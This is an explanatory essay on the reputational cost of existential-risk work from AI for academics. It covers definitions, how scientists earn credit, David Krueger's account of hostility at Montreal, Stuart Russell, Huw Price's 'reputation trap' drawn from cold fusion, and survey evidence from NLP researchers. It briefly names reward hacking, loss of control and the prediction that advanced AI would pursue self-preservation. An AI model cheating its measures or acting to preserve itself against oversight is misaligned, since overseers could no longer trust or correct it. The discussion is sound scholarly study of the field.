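# The reputational cost to academics of working on existential risk from AI

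## What is at stake for a professor who takes up the subject

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A few academics have written about it since the early 2000s. For most of that time the subject had a poor reputation in computer science departments, and a researcher who took it up could lose respect, students, grants or a job. Those losses are the reputational cost. People disagree about how large it is and how far it explains why so few senior scientists took part. Professors avoid topics for many reasons, the simplest being that they see no merit in them.

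### Existential risk, alignment and safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and defined it more broadly than extinction. His definition in *Existential Risk* covers anything that threatens to cause the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), his research centre at Oxford, advised writers that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

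A person can fit one of the two terms without fitting the other. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the local radio station WEMU that an AI disaster affecting billions of people could be years or even months away (*W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*, 2026). He was also sceptical that AI could easily kill every human being. Whether his view counts as belief in existential risk depends on what one thinks would happen to the survivors.

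AI alignment is a technical pursuit. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the emphasis currently tends to be on behaviour. AI safety is the wider field. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The field also includes robustness (safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attack), interpretability (how far people can understand a model's inner workings) and the testing of dangerous abilities. None of these definitions mentions extinction. The closest entry in Bengio and colleagues' glossary is "loss of control", in which AI systems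 come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

The field's ancestry is another matter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom started from existential risk, and describes a strong later influence from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per unit of effort. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned the worry into five engineering problems:

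- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by cheating the measure;
- scalable oversight, the supervision of work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without dangerous trials;
- robustness when the data in use differ from the data in training.

A professor could spend a career on any of the five without once asking whether humanity will survive.

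Plenty of published work looks like that. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the kind of risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers. In a typical project, a researcher takes a program that labels photographs, degrades the photographs with blur or static, and records how much worse the labels become. Another line of work in the review is machine unlearning. If a hospital must delete one patient's records after a model has learned from them, training a new model is slow and expensive, so the researcher looks for a cheaper way to remove the influence of those records. Casper and colleagues' priorities include benchmarks for whether a model's safety properties hold across many languages, since a chatbot may refuse a harmful request in English and grant it in another language.

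Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did find papers on the emergence and containment of malevolent superintelligence, but these form a small part of the smallest group. They searched two databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which catches many engineers who would never call themselves AI safety researchers. They stopped in November 2023, and they left out the online forums and most of the preprints where people worried about extinction tend to write. The review therefore doesn't show what share of self-described safety researchers fear extinction from AI. It does show that a scientist can publish a great deal of safety work without giving readers any way to guess his or her opinion of that risk.

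### How scientists earn standing, and how they spend it

Flier, in *Credit and Priority in Scientific Discovery*, calls credit the "currency of the realm" in science, both pleasant to have and necessary for a successful career. *The reward system of science* traces this idea to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in the 1950s described science as an institution that gives symbolic and material rewards to those who live up to its norms. Universities pay scientists' salaries, but other scientists make most of the judgements on which those salaries depend.

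An academic first submits a paper to a journal or, more often in computer science, to a conference, where a few other researchers read it and recommend acceptance or rejection, a process called peer review. Later researchers who build on the paper cite it, and citations are a rough public measure of influence. Early success and early failure both compound, because publications and citations help academics win the grants that pay for further work. Panels of scientists usually award these grants, which cover equipment and doctoral students. In experimental fields, the students do much of the work that goes into the next papers.

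After about six years at an American university, an assistant professor comes up for tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause. The department asks senior professors at other universities to assess the candidate. Candidates who are denied tenure normally have to leave. Prizes, named chairs and seats in learned academies come later and also depend on nominations and votes by peers.

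These judges have different information about a professor. Many machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer sees a paper's topic and stated motive but is not supposed to know who wrote it or what they have said in public. This anonymity is imperfect. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already. Someone writing a tenure letter knows who the candidate is, along with their papers, petitions and temperament. Distaste for the topic can therefore hurt a professor at every stage, while distaste for a public stance does most of its damage in decisions about tenure, hiring and honours.

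Professors can also lose standing by taking up the subject. A widely respected scientist can defend an odd idea and lose only a little respect, while a newcomer might lose their job. Tenure protects against that outcome but not the others, since a tenured professor still needs grants and students. Students don't have tenure and will take the adviser's topic into their own job searches, so a cautious student, or a considerate adviser, may avoid the subject for that reason alone.

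Some scholars think scientists' desire for credit is useful because it spreads them sensibly among competing research programmes. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), a talk built on an economic model of scientists' choices, reaches mixed conclusions about such claims. Their weakness when applied to existential risk from AI is that if peers withhold credit from a topic, scientists will work on other topics, whether or not the peers have judged it correctly.

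### Four acts with different prices

"Working on existential risk" can mean at least four things, and a professor can do some without the others. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has publicly done three of them.

A professor risks least by doing technical safety work that doesn't mention extinction. A paper on how well image classifiers handle blurred photographs, for example, is no riskier for its author than any other paper. An author from another specialty has to learn a new literature, but the same would be true of a move into computational biology.

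A professor can do nearly the same research with or without naming extinction as the reason for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out 29 research directions, such as transparency and explainability, and preference learning (inferring what people want), and explains how each might reduce the chance of human extinction. Critch and Krueger conceded that many of the directions would probably attract researchers for entirely unrelated reasons. They also stated that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, and asked which of the safety methods then in use would still work on far more capable systems. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. An ordinary paper on explainability may differ from one in their style by only a paragraph of the introduction, but a hostile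 reviewer can attack that paragraph for making a large claim that the paper's experiments cannot support.

Signing a public statement takes a minute and requires no research. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its preface says that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is short for this reason. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement and that hundreds of AI researchers signed it. Signing alongside others reduces the risk to a professor's reputation. But a signature is permanent and easy to find, and a single sentence has no room for the qualifications scientists normally use to protect themselves.

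A professor who campaigns has more at stake. Krueger has founded a nonprofit, Evitable, whose funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, describes communications campaigns, some lobbying, and the aim of making the American midterm elections a "referendum" on the continued development of the most advanced AI. He also wrote *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) for the business magazine *Fortune*, which identified him as the founder of Evitable. Before the Canadian committee, he urged immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally. Campaigning like this takes time from research. It also puts the campaigner in conflict with colleagues, some of whom make their living from the work he wants stopped, and invites the suspicion that his scientific judgement now serves a cause.

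Radio interviews like Toyama's fall somewhere between signing and campaigning. The risk of any of these acts depends on who does it, since a professor with a named chair and a postdoctoral researcher looking for a first job have different things to lose.

### Rival explanations for the absence of senior scientists

Critch and Krueger suggested in 2020 that researchers whose work bears on existential safety tend to explain it in terms of smaller, more concrete problems. If so, some of the professors who seem absent from the subject were doing the first of the four acts without saying that existential risk was their reason. Others were doing the same work for different reasons.

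Perhaps most senior scientists think the risk is negligible, or so remote that work on it now would be wasted. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, gave an example of this view in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compared building a virus by automation to assembling Lego without instructions, where the sequence, temperature and order must all be right and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He was drawing on relevant training, and nothing in his argument suggests fear of colleagues. If disbelief explains why senior scientists don't work on the risk, we would expect them to give the same low probabilities on an anonymous form as in a seminar. We would also expect them to avoid the subject even when working on it wouldn't hurt their reputations,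 and to change course when the evidence changes, whatever their peers are doing.

Scientists can also dismiss a conclusion without knowing the reasoning behind it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested this by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the field's concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Evidence that sceptics don't know the arguments would support unfamiliarity as an explanation for their scepticism, and evidence that they change their minds after reading them would support it much more. Finding many sceptics who know the arguments well would count against it.

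Some people take the risk seriously but see nothing useful they can do. They may lack a problem that a small group can solve in a few years, or they may lack the means. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the best language models are closed to everyone but their developers. If this explains their inaction, we would expect to find professors who say they are concerned but do no work on the risk until an open model, a good benchmark or a grant of computing time becomes available. We would also expect company researchers with the same beliefs to be doing the work already. Krueger is an odd case for this explanation. He told the Canadian committee that interpretability, testing and alignment are all technically inadequate, and a professor who agreed with him might well skip the laboratory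 and go straight to campaigning.

In any science, a mid-career professor who changes field gives up accumulated expertise and may face a pivot penalty, meaning that work far from their earlier papers is received less well. If these losses are the main obstacle to taking up AI safety, the same professors should be just as slow to enter a distant subject that everybody admires. Newcomers to AI safety should also come mostly from nearby fields, such as reinforcement learning or the study of adversarial attacks, and from doctoral students, who have no old field to abandon.

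If scientists fear for their reputations, what they say anonymously will differ from what they say under their own names. They will also delete the paragraph about extinction before sending a paper to a conference, and speak more freely after tenure, after retirement, or once someone more eminent has spoken. It is weaker evidence than it seems when a professor who does technical safety work refuses to sign a statement. The professor may believe in the risk but be afraid to say so, or may doubt it and be interested in robust software, and we can't tell which without knowing the professor's private opinion.

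Sincere disbelief and reputational pressure can also reinforce each other. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which one participant described scepticism as part of academic culture. Another remark was that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. Both may be true of the same department. Suppose a young professor hears colleagues laugh at the subject, never reads about it, and twenty years later tells an anonymous survey that the risk is close to zero. The survey will record sincere disbelief, even though that disbelief began with the subject's poor reputation among colleagues.

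The influence may equally run the other way: colleagues may have examined the arguments, found them poor, and thought less of the people who repeat them. That would be ordinary scientific judgement, and those people would have lost standing for being wrong in public. Stigma, strictly speaking, counts against work on a topic regardless of its quality. Showing it would require evidence that a good paper on existential risk was treated worse than an equally good paper on something else.

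Researchers can at least ask about each obstacle separately. In the survey for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which covered research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, respondents rated barriers from 1 to 5, including lack of funding, lack of time, lack of collaborators or advisers, doubts about acceptance at their usual publication venues, and concern about career opportunities. A similar survey on existential risk would separate several of the explanations above. It would have to reach scientists who never entered the field and allow for lack of time being easier to admit, even anonymously, than worry about what colleagues think.

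## How the subject came to be disreputable

Until about 2000, writing about machines overpowering their makers was either fiction or speculation. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the fear back to *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's robots. The statistician I. J. Good gave it a more serious form in the 1960s, when he argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, took up Good's idea and named human extinction as a possible result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the intelligence explosion to go well and dated it to 2045.

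The astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. He compared belief in a coming singularity, the point at which technical progress becomes too fast to follow, to the Christian belief in the Rapture. Burden calls this scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody had a formal framework or any observations to support such large claims. Rees was sympathetic to the wider subject. His own book was about how civilisation might end, and about nine years later he helped to found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Computer scientists applying for grants were unlikely to be more receptive than he was.

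Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made strong claims and bold predictions since the field's early days, partly because its core concepts are so fuzzy. Funders cut the field's money in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after such promises failed. Researchers who had learned to promise less didn't want outsiders predicting catastrophe on their behalf.

### The first advocates

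Most of the subject's early proponents came from outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute originally aimed to build advanced AI that would be friendly to humanity, and turned to the dangers only later. Yudkowsky published through the institute and on web forums. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit his long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field.

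Nick Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but in philosophy, and critics could dismiss him by listing his interests. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote the use of technology to overcome human biological limits. He was writing about existential risks by 2001, and in 2003 he proposed that we might be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. His best-known illustration of the danger from AI is a machine that has the goal of making paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory.

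The philosopher Huw Price met another early advocate, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, in a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price, Tallinn and Rees later planned the Cambridge centre together. They were an impressive group, but a machine learning researcher could fairly question how much a philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur knew about machine learning.

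### The argument at Montreal

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was unexpectedly successful. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and journalists simplified its argument and linked it to famous people. Krakovna complained in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) that the media focused "relentlessly" on the worries of Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking, when readers might wonder what AI researchers thought.

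Many AI researchers were irritated. The most detailed account comes from David Krueger, who was then a student and has since written about it in his newsletter, The Real AI. He remembers virtually all AI researchers being annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He thinks the annoyance did some good, because researchers who would happily have ignored the subject had to defend themselves in public.

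Krueger was trying to become a professional musician in late 2012 when he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks and concluded that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away. He believes he was the second person to enter the field largely out of worry about human extinction. In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, one of the few leading centres for deep learning, the method of training large layered neural networks. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the risk. Most hadn't thought about it, though a few looked forward to being replaced.

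In the first conversation on the subject that Krueger remembers, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI surpassed humans. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", after which things would be hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. This is weak evidence of a taboo, because his answer would have drawn the same reaction in most groups.

The argument on the laboratory's mailing list is better evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors and already among the most eminent people in deep learning, had gone on Radio-Canada to play down the fears that *Superintelligence* had aroused. He sent the interview to the list with an article criticising the first open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Krueger replied to everyone that he agreed more with the "alarmists", although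 not entirely. He found the letter's accompanying list of research priorities too mild, and suspected that its authors had muted it to win wider support. He wanted to refocus research radically, and he thought political change mattered even more. The thread ran to 66 replies, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11.

Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction". He also remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Bengio has since changed his mind and become a leading advocate of taking the risk seriously. Krueger says that in the years after the thread, almost everyone he talked to about the risk mocked him openly, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

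He made a stronger claim on 2 February 2026, when he testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. According to the official transcript, *Evidence* (2026), he said that for most of his time in the field human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He added that this had delayed the necessary public conversation by years.

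Krueger is a campaigner, and the claim that fear had silenced the experts helped his case for a pause. Much of his account also concerns events from a decade earlier. The mailing-list message is his only evidence from the time, and it partly contradicts his account. In it he told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He had a motive then too, because he was trying to make the subject look respectable to people who thought it silly. And a professor who writes eleven messages arguing with a master's student may be dismissive, but he is willing to discuss the topic.

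### Stuart Russell and the crowding of Mars

The subject remained disreputable even after Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took it up, which suggests that the trouble was not simply that its advocates were outsiders. Russell raised the risk on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark.

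Krueger recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that came before machine learning. Deep learning researchers had been marginal only a few years earlier. In 2009 Krueger heard a professor give an impromptu five-minute lecture on neural networks, ending with the conventional wisdom that they don't work. In 2012 Hinton's group at Toronto won the leading image recognition contest by a huge margin, and deep learning began to take over the field. Russell had earned his standing with the methods it was replacing. Journalists wanted to hear from Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, and all three played down the risk.

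Krueger suspects that AI researchers didn't want to hear that their long-awaited success might be a bad thing. That may be so, but they also had a respectable technical reason to discount Russell. Much of the early argument about existential risk assumed that a future AI would pick whichever action maximised its expected utility, and Russell's textbook described AI the same way. Burden notes that humans don't obviously behave like this and that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would. Someone who trained networks to label photographs could sincerely believe that Russell was talking about a different kind of machine.

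The most quoted dismissal came from Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford and in industry, who said that worrying about the risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars may become overcrowded one day, but nobody lives there yet, and we can't plan much for a settlement when we don't know what it would look like. The settlers would also have plenty of time to notice the crowding. By the same reasoning, research on controlling superhuman machines should wait until someone has some idea how to build one.

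Other sceptics reasoned in much the same way. Krakovna quotes a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that they kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to it, and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic. Alexander agreed with both points and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He described both camps as opposing panic and wanting a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary work. He and Krakovna were sympathetic to the worriers and had reason to make the disagreement look small. Still, if he was even roughly right, the two sides disagreed mainly about timing.

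Ng's analogy works only if there is enough time to solve the problem after it becomes visible. Krueger objects that safety might require major research breakthroughs, or an agreement among many countries, and that these could take as long as building the machines. Someone who expected human-level AI in a century, with many visible steps on the way, had good reason to agree with Ng, even without fearing what colleagues would think. But people could also repeat the analogy as a joke without having thought about how long safety research would take.

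### Polite indifference after 2016

Attitudes softened around 2016. Krueger credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and illustrated most of its five engineering problems with a robot that cleans offices. It also said that one could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. A student could now tell a supervisor that he or she worked on AI safety and point to a paper that looked like machine learning, though the paper had gained this respectability partly by setting extinction aside.

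Krueger recalled that Bengio, too, had moved fairly quickly from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid. Bengio thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it, but that most researchers had more pressing problems.

Krueger describes a conversation he kept having at conferences in these years. A stranger would ask what he worked on, and he would say that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would say that this was cool and start talking about computer vision. If Krueger then asked whether the stranger was worried about AI destroying the world, the answer was usually "not really". He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult and politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his wacky beliefs. They may instead have regarded his topic as one of the hundreds of speculative research interests at any conference.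 Some researchers were less tolerant and thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from harms that AI was already causing.

### Other witnesses, and the missing sanctions

Price also recalls the subject's poor reputation. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he describes telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that some of the issues they wanted their new centre to study were poorly regarded and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. They decided to use Cambridge's name, and those of their distinguished supporters, as a "reputational counterweight". For a workshop in 2017, the centre recruited several "mavericks", researchers who felt they had run into reputational trouble in their own work. AI risk was one of the fields they spoke about. Price was an advocate too, but he had no part in the arguments at Montreal, and the founders wouldn't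 have planned a counterweight unless they thought these issues had a poor reputation.

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had viewed people who worried about existential risk with the kind of suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Neither Krueger nor these witnesses identify anyone who lost a post, a grant or a degree over the subject. Krueger told the committee that researchers feared for their careers. He wrote 21 messages contradicting one of his supervisors in front of the whole laboratory, yet he finished his degree, earned a doctorate and is now a professor at the same university. The fear may still have been justified, because people who keep quiet give nobody a reason to punish them, and a hiring committee that finds a candidate's topic ridiculous will rarely put that in writing. There is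 good evidence that colleagues thought poorly of the subject, but little that they punished anyone for taking it up.

### Price's reputation trap

Price has a theory of how a topic can stay disreputable whatever the evidence. He calls the mechanism a reputation trap, and his main example is cold fusion.

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water. If they were right, the world had a new source of cheap, clean energy. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein dated the end of the affair to a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, about five weeks after the announcement. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) think mainstream scientists kept paying attention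 for some months longer, but agree that these scientists made up their minds very fast.

Bold claims often fail their first tests, as cold fusion did. According to Price, the trap lies in how scientists treated the subject afterwards. Cold fusion became so disreputable that any scientist who approached it with an open mind risked their own reputation, so respectable scientists stayed away. Those who kept working on it had already lost their standing and could no longer persuade anyone, however careful their experiments were. Price reports that in 2015 a physics journal declined even to send one paper on the subject to reviewers. Scientists ignored new results because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because the replications had failed in 1989. Few people were in a position to point out that this reasoning was circular, because anyone who asked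 whether scientists had closed the subject too early also came under suspicion.

Goodstein saw this happen to a friend, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi. In December 1993 Scaramuzzi gave a seminar at the University of Rome and reported that new experiments had answered each of the main criticisms of Fleischmann and Pons. The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein could tell from their questions that they hadn't taken it in. He thought they left only regretting that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

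Goodstein also noticed that exclusion made the field worse. Its papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they didn't get the normal scrutiny. The researchers felt besieged and avoided criticising one another, for fear of helping their outside critics. Under these conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish". An excluded field can therefore come to deserve its bad reputation, even if it didn't at first.

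Price accepts that reputation traps are usually useful, because they protect settled science from endless challenges. He thinks they become dangerous when looking into a claim takes little effort and wrongly dismissing it could do great harm. He suspected that some warnings about extreme technological risks were of this kind, and in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) he applies the argument to AI, reasoning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

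Cold fusion has been an awkward example for Price. In 2015 he was hopeful about the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, who claimed to have a working reactor. Rossi later sued his financial backers for refusing to pay him an $89 million success fee, and the settlement left Price with little confidence in the machine. Price had also made bets with sceptics. The three physicists who judged them in 2019 agreed with his opponents that neither Rossi nor a rival company had shown that such reactions were more likely than not. Google spent $10 million on cold fusion research and found no evidence of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Other scientists had physical reasons for doubt from the start. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a sceptical reply to Price from Why Evolution Is True, points out that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays the process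 should produce.

Price replies that his argument never required cold fusion to be real. He set his bar at a probability of 5%, and the judges were more open to the idea that the field deserved serious attention at that level. His position is consistent, but he isn't a neutral historian of the field. Messinger, Metzler and Price disclose that some of them work in it.

### How well the trap fits AI

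Some of Price's description fits the early history of AI risk. Opponents used labels like "fear-mongering" instead of arguments, and people treated interest in the topic as a sign of poor judgement. This was still happening in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price objected that the scientists they dismissed included Russell, who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures and was "a long way from the fringes".

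Research on existential risk from AI had no equivalent of the 1989 cold fusion announcement, because it had produced no result that other laboratories could try and fail to reproduce. Its advocates had no public disgrace to live down, but they also had no obvious way to win people over. Hinton's group restored the reputation of neural networks by winning a contest whose rules everyone accepted. In 2014 no contest could have shown that a machine that didn't yet exist would be dangerous.

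Journals rejected papers from cold fusion researchers, whereas many people working on AI safety never submitted theirs. Transformer reports that in 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they had given him: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Some may also have held back because they expected a hostile review, but Krueger didn't list that reason.

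The subject's bad reputation did not spread much to the people who worked on it. Russell failed to persuade the deep learning researchers, but he kept his chair and in 2016 founded a centre at Berkeley devoted to making AI compatible with human interests. Bengio conceded some points within a few years, which shouldn't happen if a topic's reputation stops people from listening to arguments. Price's model describes the years up to about 2015 fairly well, though even then the trap was not hard to escape.

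### Suspicion as a sensible filter

Scientists don't have time to read every argument that the world is about to end, so they need a way to sort them. One quick way is to ask where an argument comes from, who has checked it, and whether the people making it would notice if they were wrong. Much of the early writing on AI risk did badly on all three questions.

The main venue was LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who call themselves rationalists. It carried careful discussions of alignment alongside posts about transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics". Transformer also says the forum has historically endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger, who posts there, warned its readers that some established academics placed them on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and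 feel very sure. LessWrong's more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits members who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in.

There were decent reasons for publishing this way. Peer review in computer science is slow and often careless, and the forums offered fast, detailed replies. But an outside reader couldn't tell whether a post had survived criticism from anyone who didn't already share its assumptions. Saphra's comparison to a missionary fits this problem well, because a missionary may be right, but he wants you to agree with him, his friends already do, and he can't offer you a test.

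People inside the community could also suffer for criticising it. Luke Kemp and a co-author, both of whom worked on existential risk, argued in a paper that the field's methods lacked rigour. The co-author wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some of the quarrels were about whether donors might stop funding them. Their experience resembles what Goodstein saw among cold fusion researchers, and an outsider who knew of it would have had another reason to be wary of the field's internal agreement.

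Price would say that the stakes override all this. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Few sceptics in 2014 could have claimed to be that certain. But his principle only helps us decide whether a danger deserves some attention, not how much it deserves or which of many dangers should get it. People could also exploit the principle by describing a bigger disaster, which would then deserve attention at a lower probability.

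In practice the two positions were compatible. If Alexander was right that even the sceptics wanted a couple of bright people to look into the problem, most researchers could reasonably have ignored it and still wished those few well. Filtering what they read to save time explains why they didn't read Bostrom or the forums, but not why they would mock a student who did, since mockery saves no time and discourages the few people the sceptics wanted working on the problem. Nor does it explain the treatment of Russell, who had the credentials the outsiders lacked. Some researchers had technical reasons to doubt him, but those who dismissed him with a label, without looking at his argument, come closest to showing stigma in the strict sense.

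## Fear of colleagues or honest disagreement: what surveys can show

Most of the people who describe the bad reputation of work on existential risk from AI had taken it up themselves, so they can't tell us why most of their colleagues never did. Surveys include some of those colleagues. They cover whether AI researchers think a catastrophe is plausible, what they know about the arguments and what worries them most. Because the surveys don't cover reputation, we have to infer the role of fear from the pattern of answers.

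### Pluralistic ignorance and how to detect it

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that few others do. For example, when a speaker asks for questions after a baffling lecture, the confused listeners may all stay silent out of embarrassment, and each may conclude from the others' silence and calm faces that everyone else has understood.

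Something similar could happen in a computer science department if 40 of its 100 researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but each of them believed only ten colleagues would agree. All 40 might keep quiet to avoid looking eccentric, so nobody would have a reason to revise that estimate. The subject would then stay disreputable even though a large minority took it seriously. Publishing the true figure might be enough to get people talking.

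Asking researchers only for their own views won't detect pluralistic ignorance, because 40% would agree whether or not they knew that the others agreed. A survey also needs to ask them what share of their colleagues they think would agree. An average guess far below the true share points to pluralistic ignorance. If the average guess is about right, those who keep quiet probably have some reason other than misjudging their colleagues' views.

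### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put both questions to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They suspected that false beliefs about colleagues do harm. Their first example was a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects the field not to value it and reviewers to reject it. They ran the survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

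Respondents chose whether to agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no neutral option, though they could say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer. They then guessed what share of the field's active authors would agree at least weakly, choosing one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged these guesses, treating each as the midpoint of its band.

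Two of the statements bear on existential risk. One was that understanding the potential development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. AGI usually means a machine that can handle any intellectual task a person can, but Michael and colleagues left the definition to the respondents. The other was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The table shows both statements alongside four others from the survey.

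| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | −30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% | +29 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | +19 |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | +16 |
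| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% | −1 |

NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 guessed their colleagues' views on AGI and on AI catastrophe almost exactly. They overestimated the field's faith in scaling by 30 points and underestimated its interest in neighbouring sciences by 29, so the method could detect large misperceptions in this group. The stigma account depends most on researchers thinking that worry about an AI catastrophe is rarer than it is, and on average these respondents did not think so.

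The stigma account fits the Industrial Revolution question a little better. Nearly three quarters of respondents thought change on that scale was plausible, but their average guess of how many would agree was well below that. Perhaps people felt awkward saying so aloud. Michael and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for such gaps: people who don't know the answer guess something near 50%. This would make any popular view look underestimated.

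The result on AGI as a priority is weaker evidence that respondents knew what their colleagues thought. If they had no idea and guessed about half, they would have landed near the true 58% by luck. The result on catastrophe is stronger evidence, because the average guess of 37% is well below half, so respondents must have had some sense that most of their colleagues would disagree.

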